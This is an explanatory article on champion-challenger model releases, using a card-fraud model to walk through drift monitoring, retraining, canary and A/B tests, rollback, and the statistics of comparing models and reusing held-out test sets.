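# Champion-challenger model releases with drift monitoring, automatic rollback and held-out tests

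## How the pipeline works and which failures it should catch

Champion-challenger release is a method of replacing a machine-learning model that is already in service. The current model is the champion, a candidate to replace it is a challenger, and the gate is the rule that decides whether the challenger takes over. Banks, insurers and online shops use the method for models that make the same kind of decision many times a day and lose accuracy as customers and markets change. In an automated pipeline, software trains a challenger on a schedule or when new data arrive, tests it on stored cases, tries it on live traffic in stages, and restores the old champion if the challenger does worse. Engineers call the surrounding discipline MLOps, short for machine-learning operations. Google Cloud's *MLOps* divides the automation into continuous integration (testing every change to the code), continuous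 delivery (shipping it) and continuous training. Ordinary software has no counterpart to continuous training, because a payroll program, for example, does not lose accuracy when shoppers change their habits, as a model can.

The name "champion-challenger" comes from consumer credit. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, sells lenders an account-management system called TRIAD, which launched in the mid-1980s, according to the company's *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management*. The champion and challengers were whole strategies, each combining business rules and risk models. A lender kept its current strategy for most customers and tried a variant, perhaps with a looser rule for accepting risk, on less than a tenth of them. FICO's *How to Get Started with Adaptive Control* says cases should be assigned to the challenger at random. The full effect of a credit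 decision can take months or years to appear, as FICO's *Adaptive Control* points out, which is one reason to run several challengers at once. Baker, in *FICO*, recalls the company trying hundreds of offers on different pools of bank customers and says the same kind of testing has since spread across the internet.

The other half comes from staged software release. In a canary deployment, software teams give a new version to a small share of users first and withdraw it if something breaks. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, describe this as standard practice in software engineering but find little formal study of how well it transfers to models on changing data. They warn that the data may shift during the comparison, and that the new model may have been trained on data that already had the problem.

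### A fraud model whose labels come late

To illustrate the stages, suppose a processor handles a million card payments a day. Its model gives each payment a fraud score from 0 to 100 and blocks everything above 50. *How we built it*, the payment company Stripe's account of its own fraud system from about 2023, provides realistic figures: roughly one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, the system decides in under 100 milliseconds, and it wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. At those rates, the hypothetical processor would face about 1,000 attempted frauds a day and wrongly block about 1,000 legitimate payments.

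The processor can take days or weeks to learn whether a prediction was right, and this wait is called the label delay. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues) describes two ways a working system gets its answers. Investigators telephone the holders of the few cards with the most suspicious payments and report back quickly. For all other cards, the company waits for cardholders to dispute a charge, and after a set period, such as a month, it labels every undisputed payment as genuine. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) measured the delay for cards that thieves had used. Investigators had blocked 1% of these cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most of the others took up to ten days, and some cardholders reported frauds weeks afterwards.

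Delayed labels eventually arrive, but a payment that the model blocks never gets a label, because nobody can dispute a charge that did not go through. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats these as different problems. A delay unrelated to the model and the true answer only makes measured performance lag behind true performance. If outcomes are missing because of the model's own decisions, the measurement is biased, and waiting longer does not correct it.

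### Monitoring, and three ways for the data to change

For each payment, the processor stores the inputs, the score, the action and the model version, and adds the label when it arrives. Sadeghian and colleagues divide metrics into two groups by how soon they are available. Metrics computed from inputs alone, such as the share of payments with a missing country, are up to date, while those that need labels, such as the share of frauds caught, lag by the full label delay. The processor's dashboard therefore shows last month's accuracy alongside today's input metrics.

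Covariate shift is a change in P(*x*), the mix of payments, while P(*y* | *x*), the chance that a payment with given features is fraudulent, stays the same. Here *x* is what the processor can see of a payment (amount, country, hour, merchant) and *y* is whether it is fraudulent. For example, people buy more in December, and more of it abroad and late at night, but a late foreign purchase of a given size is as risky as it was in June. A model that learned the relation between *x* and *y* well can stay in use, though many of the payments it now scores are of a kind that was rare in its training data.

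Concept drift is a change in P(*y* | *x*). Stripe reports that over nearly seven years fraud moved from mainly stolen-card purchases to a growing mix that includes high-speed card testing, in which thieves make small payments to find out which card numbers work. A burst of one-dollar charges that once came from a child buying games may now be theft, and a model fitted to the old relationship fails to flag it.

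Data corruption occurs when an upstream fault alters the recorded inputs while shoppers and thieves behave as before. For example, a broken feed might report every card as issued in the same country. The observed P(*x*) changes but the relation the model should learn does not, so Sadeghian and colleagues class any adaptation to the corruption as an error. A monitor that tracks only the error rate may not distinguish corruption from concept drift.

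A drift detector, a statistical test that compares recent data with a reference period, usually raises the alarm, and either software or an engineer decides how to respond. Monitoring can raise false alarms and miss real problems. The December rush can trigger an alarm when no new model is needed. A new fraud scheme built from ordinary-looking payments triggers no alarm in the checks that run before fraud labels arrive. If the scheme gets 100 extra frauds a day past the model, about 3,000 will go through in the month before the labels are complete, minus any that investigators find early.

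### When to retrain, and on which payments

The simplest trigger for retraining is a schedule. The pipeline in Google Cloud's *Build a pipeline for continuous model training* runs periodically or when someone adds new data. It trains the model, uploads it to a store of versions, evaluates it and sends an email. The fraud system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe usually retrains once a day, in the evening, when enough investigators' reports have come in. Cash App's *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model* describes a method that forecasts the costs of retraining and of waiting, allows for uncertainty in the forecast, and retrains only when that would cost less.

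Sadeghian and colleagues set three conditions that must all hold: a detector has flagged drift, at least 70% of the labels in the training window have arrived, and the champion has lost more than a set amount of accuracy. If drift is evident but too few labels have arrived, their system alerts a person and leaves the champion in place. The label requirement matters a great deal for a fraud model. If the processor trained on everything up to yesterday and counted undisputed payments as genuine, about 70% of the cards that thieves first used yesterday would be mislabelled in the training data, based on the timing that Nguyen and colleagues measured. The challenger would then learn to treat the newest frauds as genuine payments.

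The remedy is to leave a gap between the validation data and the launch. Manapat's talk about Stripe's fraud system, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, describes a model trained on payments from January to September, validated on October's payments and launched on 31 December. The gap of about 60 days gives disputes time to come in, but it also means the model is already two months out of date on its first day.

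Manapat then describes repeating the exercise a year later with the same features, algorithm and amount of data. The new model did much worse on the validation data and was also worse in production. He does not think fraudsters' adaptation explains so large a drop. The earlier model had spent the year blocking the payments it scored as most suspicious, so those frauds had no outcomes and were missing from the next model's training data. Nathan's *Train, Evaluate, Repeat* lists this as one of the three major machine-learning problems in building Stripe's system.

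Stripe's answer was to let some suspicious payments through on purpose. In Manapat's made-up example, 100,000 of a million payments score above 50. The company blocks 95% of these and lets a random 5%, or 5,000, proceed; 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 high scorers, so an estimated 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent, and the model's precision (the share of its blocks that are right) is 80%. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50 and went through, so the model catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, a recall of 0.89. Each of the 5,000 also counts 20 times in training. A refinement lets through more payments near the threshold, where the model is least sure, and hardly any at a score of 100. It then weights each payment by one over its chance of getting through. Gathering this information causes real fraud losses, so someone has to set a budget for it.

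By the end of this stage, the processor should have on file the challenger, the exact data and code that produced it, and a record of which payments were held out of its training.

### The held-out test

Those unseen payments form the held-out set, which consists of labelled cases that the training loop cannot reach. The training loop includes everything that shapes the next model, such as the data, the reward or score it optimises, the tuning, any automated agents, and the people who look at results and decide what to try next. The fraud model's held-out payments should come after the training period, because the challenger will have to judge future payments. *SR-Fraud* (2026) enforces the same separation when it replays historical records to test a fraud system built on a language model. The records contain every outcome, but the replay hides each cycle's outcomes until two cycles later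 to mimic the delay before disputes arrive.

Both models score the same held-out payments, and software compares the results. Accuracy is useless for this comparison because, with one fraud in 1,000 payments, a model that blocks nothing is right 99.9% of the time. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues prefer to count the frauds a model finds within the number of alerts investigators can check in a day, which is closer to what the company needs. The gate then applies a non-inferiority margin, which is how much worse than the champion the challenger can perform and still pass. Some loss is acceptable because a challenger that is slightly weaker on October's payments may have learned to detect a scheme that only became common in September, and that ability will be more useful in January.

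The gate can be fully automatic or include human review. *SR-Fraud* deploys its updates directly in the experiments but allows for optional human review in production. Either way, the team usually sees the result and builds the next challenger with it in mind. An audit set is a held-out set whose results never return to the training loop. A bad challenger gets past the gate when the held-out payments do not resemble future ones. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), on quality control for company AI systems, gives this as the reason to run a live test as well, since a fix can do well on a curated set and fail on the many odd cases in real documents.

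### Shadow test, canary release and A/B test

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to models that learn by trial and error, puts held-out tests and simulation first, followed by a shadow test and a limited canary release. It allows full deployment only after the operators have tested monitoring and rollback.

In a shadow test, the challenger scores every live payment and the processor stores the scores, but the champion still makes the decisions. Engineers compare the two sets of scores and look for obvious faults, such as responses that take longer than 100 milliseconds, missing inputs, or a challenger that would block one payment in ten. Disagreement alone is weak evidence of a fault, because a good challenger should disagree with a stale champion if the relation between inputs and fraud has changed. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that rejecting challengers for disagreement would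 discard the ones the process is meant to find. Engineers can later use labels to settle some disagreements. If the champion approved a payment that the challenger would have blocked, the processor learns the outcome within weeks. If the champion chose to block the payment, the processor learns the outcome only if the payment was among those it let through at random.

In a canary release, the challenger makes real decisions on a small share of traffic. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* suggests around 10%, with automatic rollback if live measurements get worse. Sadeghian and colleagues start at 20%, then send all traffic to the challenger for a second trial period while the old champion keeps scoring in the background for comparison.

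At the invented processor, a 10% canary covers 100,000 payments a day, about 100 of them fraudulent. If labels arrive as fast as Nguyen and colleagues found, the processor will know about roughly 30 of those frauds after one day. An automatic rollback in the first hours can therefore respond to crashes, slow responses or a jump in the share of blocked payments, but hardly at all to missed fraud. A canary that lasts an afternoon tests the software, but to test fraud detection the processor has to run the canary for weeks, or at least wait weeks before reading the results.

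An A/B test also sends live traffic to both versions, but sources define the term differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses it for any setup that actually sends a fraction of cases through the new model. FICO reserves it for an even split between two variants, usually of something simple like an advertisement or a button. It is more useful to distinguish A/B tests from champion-challenger tests by their purpose.

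| | What the challenger decides | What it is for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow test | Nothing | Finding faults before any customer feels them | How customers and thieves respond to the challenger's decisions |
| Canary release | A small share of payments, growing in steps | Limiting the damage from a bad challenger | Rare or slow harm, because the sample is small and the labels are late |
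| A/B test | A fixed random share, often half | Measuring how much better or worse the challenger is | Little, given time, but a bad challenger reaches many more customers |

### Promotion, the registry and the way back

A challenger that passes becomes the champion, which takes only a small change in a well-designed system. The model registry stores every version. In the registry of MLflow, a widely used open-source tool, each version has a number, a link to the training run that produced it, and tags, such as one showing whether it has passed its checks. A movable label, "champion" in MLflow's own example, points to one version, and the serving software loads whichever version has the label. An engineer or a script promotes version 8 by moving the label from 7 to 8, and rolls back by returning it to 7.

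Version 7 has to be ready before an emergency, because building a replacement during one takes too long. Stripe's training run alone takes just under two hours, even after a redesign that cut the time by more than 85%, and the new model would still need testing. If data has been corrupted, there may also be no sound recent data to train on. Some operators keep a full production environment ready as well as a saved model file. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes blue-green deployment, in which the operator maintains two identical production environments and can switch traffic from one to the other.

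Rollback can fail if the old model needs an input that the data pipeline has stopped computing, or if somebody restores the model without the blocking threshold that went with it. Even a successful rollback doesn't reverse payments that the bad challenger approved. The restored champion is also older than the model it replaces, so if the processor retrained because of a new kind of fraud, it still has that problem. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore set different retraining rules depending on the cause of the rollback. Their system forbids retraining after corruption until the inputs have been clean for a while or a time limit runs out, but after a merely poor challenger it allows an early retry if accuracy falls far enough.

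### Two threats

Most of this pipeline exists because the world changes after a model is trained. Monitoring should detect the change, retraining should update the model to reflect it, and the canary release should reveal a challenger trained on outdated data. Rollback can undo a bad update made in response to change, but it doesn't help the model adapt.

The other threat is internal, because the training loop can produce models that score well without doing the job. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure stops being a good guide once people steer by it, even if no one cheats. If the fraud team tests 500 variants on the same October payments and keeps the best, part of the winner's score comes from quirks of that month. If the company judges models by disputes per million payment requests, a model improves its score by blocking more honest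 customers, because blocked payments never cause disputes. The labels create a subtler version of the problem. Undisputed payments count as genuine after a month, so a small fraud that the cardholder overlooked is recorded as a success for the model that missed it.

The held-out set is the pipeline's main defence, and it works best against the first of those faults, especially as an audit set whose scores nobody can tune against. A canary release also helps, because its payments did not exist when the team was tuning. Neither helps if the measure is wrong. Judging a canary on disputes will favour the model that blocks too much, just as the offline test did. To catch that, the processor needs outcomes that do not depend on the model's choices, such as those from Stripe's random sample of payments let through. To find the overlooked frauds, it would have to telephone a random sample of cardholders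 who never complained, which is a form of what *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* calls stochastic auditing.

The defences against the two threats also interfere with each other. Frequent retraining keeps the fraud model current, but each new challenger is another attempt to pass the same gate. Locking away a held-out set prevents tuning on it, but its payments get older each month, and the team has to wait for disputes to come in before replacing them with newer ones.

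## The statistics of comparing a challenger with the champion

Suppose the champion and a challenger score the same 10,000 held-out cases, and the challenger gets 9,020 right to the champion's 8,970. This lead of half a percentage point could be luck, and another 10,000 cases might have favoured the champion. The totals alone are not enough to judge how likely that is, because it also depends on how many cases both models got wrong.

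| | Champion right | Champion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger right | 8,790 | 230 |
| Challenger wrong | 180 | 800 |

On 9,590 cases the models are both right or both wrong, so those cases don't show which is better. If the models were equally good, each of the other 410 would be like the toss of a fair coin. In 410 tosses, the gap between heads and tails has a standard deviation of √410, or about 20, so a gap of 50 gives a statistic of 50/√410 ≈ 2.5. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 1.4% of the time. This is McNemar's test, which has several versions. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts 1 from the gap before squaring it, which makes the result slightly more cautious. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), on a Yiddish language model, uses the exact coin-toss probability. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, does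 the same when there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

An analyst with only the totals would have to treat them as results from two separate samples. At about 90% accuracy, each total has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so the standard error of their difference is √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42. The same half-point lead then gives a statistic of only about 1.2, and chance alone would produce one at least that large, in either direction, nearly a quarter of the time.

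The unpaired test is weaker because it allows for one model having drawn easier cases, which cannot happen when both score the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide to testing language models, uses the general relation:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term is the reduction in variance from pairing, and it is larger when the two models tend to fail on the same cases. Here it removes more than three-quarters of the variance, so an unpaired comparison would need over four times as many cases for the same precision. *evalci* offers unpaired tests for models when only their overall accuracy is public, but a company that stores both models can always run them on the same cases.

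Even a paired test understates the standard error if the cases come in groups. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Testing a fraud model on 20 payments made with one stolen card causes the same problem, because a model that misses one will probably miss the rest. The payment company should treat all the payments on a card as one group when it computes the standard error.

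### How many cases a gate needs

Miller also gives a formula for the number of cases. For a test with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it comes to:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v* / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and *v* is the variance of the case-by-case difference between the models. For right-or-wrong answers, *v* is roughly the share of cases on which exactly one model is right, which is 4.1% in the example. At that rate, a gate needs about 3,200 cases to detect a difference of one point, 12,900 for half a point and 322,000 for a tenth of a point. Halving the difference quadruples the number of cases needed. The 10,000 cases in the example are slightly too few to detect a true advantage of half a point for the challenger, which the test will find only about 70% of the time.

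Rare outcomes make this harder. At the invented processor, 10,000 payments contain only about ten frauds. The processor needs nearly two weeks of traffic to detect a half-point change in the share of frauds it catches, even if it learns about every fraud. All these figures also assume that nobody used the test cases to choose the challenger.

### Checking a canary before it finishes

A canary release loses the advantage of pairing, because only one model decides what happens to each payment. Suppose the champion misses 11% of frauds. The processor's 10% canary receives about 100 frauds a day, so an equally good challenger would miss 11 a day and one that is five points worse would miss 16. Detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about five days of traffic, plus the wait for cardholders to dispute the charges. Detecting a loss of one point takes more than three months. Teams can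 shorten a canary by adjusting for how each user or device behaved before the test. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) did this with data from a video-streaming canary.

Few teams will leave a canary alone for that long, and they shouldn't if it might be harming customers. But each extra check with an ordinary test increases the chance of mistaking random variation for a fault. According to figures that Armitage and colleagues published in 1969, reported in *Sequential Analysis*, a 5% false-alarm rate rises to 14.2% after five equally spaced looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000. According to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), someone who keeps checking until a result is significant will always get one. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022)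 simulated 100 canaries at Netflix in which the old and new versions were identical. When they tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs, two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100. With automatic rollback, each of those alarms would have withdrawn a sound release. Teams that repeatedly check for an improvement will likewise promote some challengers that are no better than the champion.

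Alpha spending lets a team look at results more than once while keeping the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Before the test starts, the team decides how much of the 5% it may have used by the time a given share of the data is in, then sets the threshold for each look to match. In Penn State's *Alpha Spending Function approach*, the threshold is 0.012 for an interim look at a quarter of the information and 0.04 for the final look. The sum is slightly more than 0.05 because both looks use the early data, so their errors overlap. Demets and Lan's *Interim analysis* reviews the method for clinical trials, where it leaves investigators some freedom over when they look.

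An always-valid confidence sequence lets a team check the results after every observation and stop at any time, without planning the checks in advance. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size fixed in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The test that Lindon and colleagues built this way raised no false alarms in the same 100 simulations. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a similar result in simulated surveys checked after every ten respondents. Ordinary tests gave far too many false positives, while the always-valid test kept the false positive rate below 5%.

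Methods that allow continuous monitoring give wider intervals. With the formulas that Lindon and colleagues give, the band around a measured distribution after 10,000 observations is ±1.4 percentage points for a single look and ±2.8 for continuous monitoring, so the same precision takes more than four times the data. Their method covers the whole distribution so that it can catch a fault affecting only the slowest connections. Tests of a simple average need less extra data. Spotify's *Experimentation RFP*, a page for buyers of its testing software, puts the extra data at a few percent for planned looks and as much as 50% for always-valid methods. Spotify itself uses alpha spending, according to its *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*. Adobe has built confidence sequences into its commercial testing service, and *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*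 (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) reports checks of them on thousands of real experiments.

Continuous monitoring is most useful when outcomes arrive immediately. In one Netflix canary, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the sequential test detected it in 11 seconds. In another, the test detected slower video starts in 65 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the older method would have needed 30 minutes or more. Both examples are successes that Netflix chose to publish. A fraud model's labels arrive late, so it makes sense to monitor crashes and the share of blocked payments continuously, and to check fraud losses at a few scheduled times as disputes come in.

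The Netflix test of event counts also assumes that events occur at a steady rate. That assumption fails over a long canary because people use the service more at some hours than others. The paper suggests comparing each version's share of the events instead, using the method in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020). If a challenger with 10% of the traffic performs as well as the champion, it should account for about 10% of the missed frauds at any hour.

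### Proving better, and proving not much worse

A superiority test passes the challenger only if the whole interval for the difference lies above zero. A non-inferiority test passes it if the whole interval lies above −ε, where ε is the chosen margin. In the opening example, the paired interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9 points in the challenger's favour, so the challenger passes both. If the 230 and the 180 were swapped, the interval would run from −0.9 to −0.1. The challenger would then be demonstrably worse than the champion but still pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of one point.

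A gate that promotes every challenger "not significantly worse" than the champion doesn't show that the challenger is better or that any loss is acceptably small. The gate also becomes more lenient as the test set gets smaller. With 500 cases instead of 10,000, the confidence interval for the difference is about ±1.8 points, so a challenger that is 1.5 points worse passes more often than not. Uber's system for releasing app features avoids this problem. It automatically reverts a feature if it detects harm beyond a threshold, and it calls a release safe only when it has data from enough users to rule out a loss larger than that threshold. For a typical metric and a threshold of 3%, that takes about 18,000 users for 90% confidence.

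Many models are judged on more than one measure. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) defines an acceptable update as one that is non-inferior on every measure and superior on at least one. This rule could allow an update to a diagnostic model that catches noticeably more disease but raises slightly more false alarms, whereas a rule requiring improvement on every measure would reject it.

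### Losing accuracy through a chain of acceptable updates

A non-inferiority margin limits the loss from one update, but the losses can add up. Suppose the margin is one point, the first champion is 90% accurate, and each challenger is half a point worse than the model it replaces. On 10,000 cases like those above, each challenger has roughly a 70% chance of passing. After 20 promotions, accuracy has fallen to 80% and the error rate has doubled. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a name from drug trials in which researchers tested each new drug against the most recent one to pass.

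Feng and colleagues simulated the problem in response to a US Food and Drug Administration proposal to let makers of medical software update their models under a protocol agreed in advance. The margin was five points on both sensitivity (the share of sick patients the model flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). In a scenario built to cause creep, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measures swapped with each proposal, so both were lower after any two updates. They also tested models whose quality rose and then alternately fell and recovered, and models that kept improving in large steps. The table gives sensitivity, averaged over 50 runs.

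| Approval policy | Steady decline, final model | Rising and falling quality, final model | Large improvements, average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.682 |
| Approve everything | Uninformative | 0.711 | 0.790 |
| Test against the first model | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.779 |
| Test against the current champion | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.771 |
| Test against all approved models, with an error budget | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.753 |

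Testing against the current champion, as an ordinary champion-challenger pipeline does, lost more than seven points in the steady decline. Testing against the first model prevented that, but once the models had improved, it allowed the later gains to be lost. The policy in the last row avoided both losses. It compares each challenger with every approved model, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failed test. It also keeps the expected number of bad approvals in a 15-step window below 0.2. Each challenger's tests use part of this allowance, which becomes available again when those tests leave the window.

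The extra caution delays the adoption of good models. When every update was a large improvement, this delay made the budgeted policy's sensitivity 1.8 points lower on average than that of testing against the current champion, though the final models were nearly equal. (A 4% gap between final models appears in the paper's text for a related policy, but not in its results.) The larger weakness is that the guarantee assumes a stable population. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking of the models change over time, the policy approved models that happened to be ahead at that moment, and did worse on average than keeping the first model. They suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

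*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) drops the assumption of a stable population. The method runs several weighted approval policies side by side, from approving almost everything to using no model at all. After each batch of labelled data, it multiplies each policy's weight by exp(−λ × loss), where λ controls how fast a policy that does badly loses influence. The system can also abstain from a prediction for a fixed penalty. If the population changes by only a limited amount at each step, the average loss stays below that penalty plus a margin. This guarantee covers only the average, so a bad release can still happen.

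In simulations with four patterns of change, repeated significance tests did well on stable data and badly when the data shifted after each approval. A standard method designed for hostile conditions did the reverse. Feng's method, which chose among 12 policies, matched or beat the best fixed policy every time. Its advantage was smaller on real records. Feng simulated quarterly updates to a hospital model using data on more than 40,000 intensive-care patients from 2009 to 2019. Approving every update gave an average loss of 0.075, and the new method gave about 0.08. On ten years of Yelp reviews, repeated significance tests did best and the new method came close. The method's main value is to protect a company from choosing a poor policy when it cannot tell in advance which one will suit its data. To use it, the company needs a practical way to abstain and correct labels for a random sample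 of the whole population at every step.

### New errors behind a better average

The 180 cases that only the champion got right are negative flips, meaning errors that the update introduces. They make up nearly a fifth of the challenger's 980 errors. They don't show up in the average because the challenger also corrects 230 of the champion's errors, but those corrections don't help a customer whose card worked last week and fails today. Staff who have learned where the old model goes wrong also won't know where to look for the new errors.

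A challenger can get 50 more cases right than the champion by fixing 50 errors and adding none, or by fixing 1,050 and adding 1,000. McNemar's test gives a z-score of about 7 for the first challenger and 1.1 for the second, so it favours updates that change fewer results. But with enough cases at the same rates, the second would also pass. A release gate can cap new errors (negative flips) separately, or weight each one by the harm it does. A tight cap favours challengers that resemble the champion, which is undesirable if the champion is out of date.

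A challenger can also improve overall while getting worse on one group. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 cases are domestic payments and 1,000 are foreign. The challenger could gain 100 correct answers on domestic payments and lose 50 on foreign ones. Overall accuracy would rise by half a point, while accuracy on foreign payments would fall by five points. A gate can catch a loss that large by testing the group separately. But with only 1,000 cases and the same rate of disagreement, it cannot reliably detect a loss smaller than about 1.8 points.

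A team that tests 20 independent groups at the 5% level and investigates every significant loss will have at least one false alarm 64% of the time. The gate could instead require the challenger to pass a non-inferiority test in every group. This needs no correction for the number of tests, because a challenger that is unacceptable in any group must still pass that group's test. But good challengers would then fail too often. One with an 80% chance of passing in each of ten independent groups would pass all ten only 11% of the time.

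### Outcomes that the champion has already shaped

All these tests assume that the company knows the right answer for every case. But a rejected loan application, like a blocked payment, never gets a label. This problem is known as selective labels. Suppose a bank's champion approved 70,000 of 100,000 applicants. The challenger would approve the same number, but it would replace 10,000 of them with people the champion rejected. The bank knows that 1,200 of the 10,000 applicants the challenger would drop defaulted. It has no repayment records for the 10,000 the challenger would add, so it can't tell from its records whether the challenger would reduce defaults. There would be 400 fewer defaults if 8% of the added applicants defaulted, and 400 more if 16% did.

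Shortcuts can bias the comparison toward either model. If the bank counts defaults among approved applicants only, it includes the 1,200 defaults the challenger would avoid but misses any it would add. Treating every rejected applicant as a defaulter makes all of the champion's rejections count as correct.

Random exploration partly solves this problem. Stripe, for example, lets some suspicious payments through. If the bank approved a random 5% of the people its champion rejects, it would make 1,500 extra loans, about 500 of them to people the challenger would have approved. Those 500 are enough to estimate that group's default rate to within about three points and to distinguish 8% from 16%. The bank bears the losses on all 1,500. It can reduce them, as Stripe does, by letting through fewer of the riskiest cases, but a few loans then count for much of the estimate, which makes it less precise.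 If some applicants have no chance of approval, weighting can't make up for their missing outcomes.

Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome, which researchers call performative prediction. Suppose a hospital's champion predicts a 40% risk of death for each of 100 patients, so staff treat them urgently and only 20 die. A challenger that predicted a 20% risk for the same patients now appears accurate, and the champion appears to have overestimated the risk. If the hospital promotes the challenger and staff stop treating similar patients urgently, about 40 in every 100 will die. Feng and colleagues raise this concern about a blood test for cancer, whose result affects what patients and doctors do next, so there may be no way to measure the true answer. They exclude models that predict the effect of a treatment, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without it.

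The most direct remedy is to assign people at random to the champion or the challenger and compare results for each group as a whole, such as deaths per 1,000 patients or profit per 1,000 applicants. The bank then doesn't need to know how rejected applicants would have behaved, and the hospital's figures include the effect of the treatment that each model prompts. A live trial can therefore contradict a careful offline test. The trial can still mislead if the groups affect each other, for example when a thief whose payment the champion blocks tries again and reaches the challenger. A small trial also gives thieves little reason to adapt to the challenger, so the fraud it faces after full release may be different.

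## How often a held-out set can be reused and what it misses

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that nobody used the held-out cases to choose the challenger. That is true of the first challenger, but if it fails and the team tests a changed version, the new version depends partly on the held-out cases, even though nobody on the team has seen them. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping test data in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, because reusing it makes the error look too low, sometimes by a lot. A company that retrains every month never reaches the end of its analysis, and it can rarely collect a new test set for every challenger.

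### How pass/fail answers give the test away

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine-learning competitions that uses only scores. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no labels, all decided by coin toss, so no model can really beat 50%. The attacker submits 1,000 random sets of answers and keeps those that score at least 50%. By luck, these average about 50.6%. The attacker then combines them by majority vote on each case. The small advantages add up, and the combined answers score about 61% on the 4,000 test cases but still 50% on any others. The attacker only has to know whether each submission reached 50%, so a gate that reported only pass or fail at that level would leak just as much.

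A developer who starts from a good champion and makes small changes can pass a gate that random guesses would never pass. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated this with a test set of 100 cases and 50 proposed changes. The original model was already the best possible, so the gate should have rejected every change. The simulated developer raised or lowered the weight on an irrelevant input, and went further in the same direction whenever the gate approved. Models were compared by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A gate that tested each change at the 10% level, with no correction for reuse, approved at least one inferior model in 75% of runs. By the end, the approvals implied a gain of at least 0.02, but the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average.

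### How many labels each answer costs

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a release gate that calculates how many labelled cases a team needs for a given number of tests. It starts with one model chosen before the test. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the chance that the model's accuracy on *n* cases exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε is at most exp(−2*n*ε²). Setting this bound equal to δ, the risk the team will accept, gives *n* = −ln δ / (2ε²).

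If the team fixes *H* models in advance, the gate can allow each of them a risk of δ/*H*, and the total stays below δ. Once developers see the answers, the next model may depend on them. There are two possible second models, one for a pass and one for a fail, then four possible third models, and *H* answers allow 2^*H* histories. However clever the developers are, their strategy determines what they would submit after each history, so every model they could ever submit is on a list that existed before the first test. The gate therefore allows each history a risk of δ/2^*H*, which gives:

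*n* = (*H* ln 2 − ln δ) / (2ε²)

For 32 answers and δ = 0.0001, the numerator is 22.2 + 9.2 = 31.4. The gate needs about 6,279 labels to measure accuracy to within five points and about 156,955 to measure it to within one point.

| Error allowed | One model | 32 models, results hidden | 32 models, pass/fail reported | 32 models, new test set each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,843 | 2,536 | 6,279 | 81,152 |
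| 2.5 points | 7,369 | 10,141 | 25,113 | 324,512 |
| 1 point | 46,052 | 63,381 | 156,955 | 2,028,192 |

Reusing one set takes far fewer labels than collecting 32, even with the extra labels needed to offset the information that leaks. But this calculation holds only if developers learn nothing about the test cases beyond a pass or a fail. If the gate reported accuracy to the nearest tenth of a point, each result could take 1,001 values, and 32 results at one-point precision would require about 1.15 million labels. The calculation is useless if an engineer reads through the failed cases.

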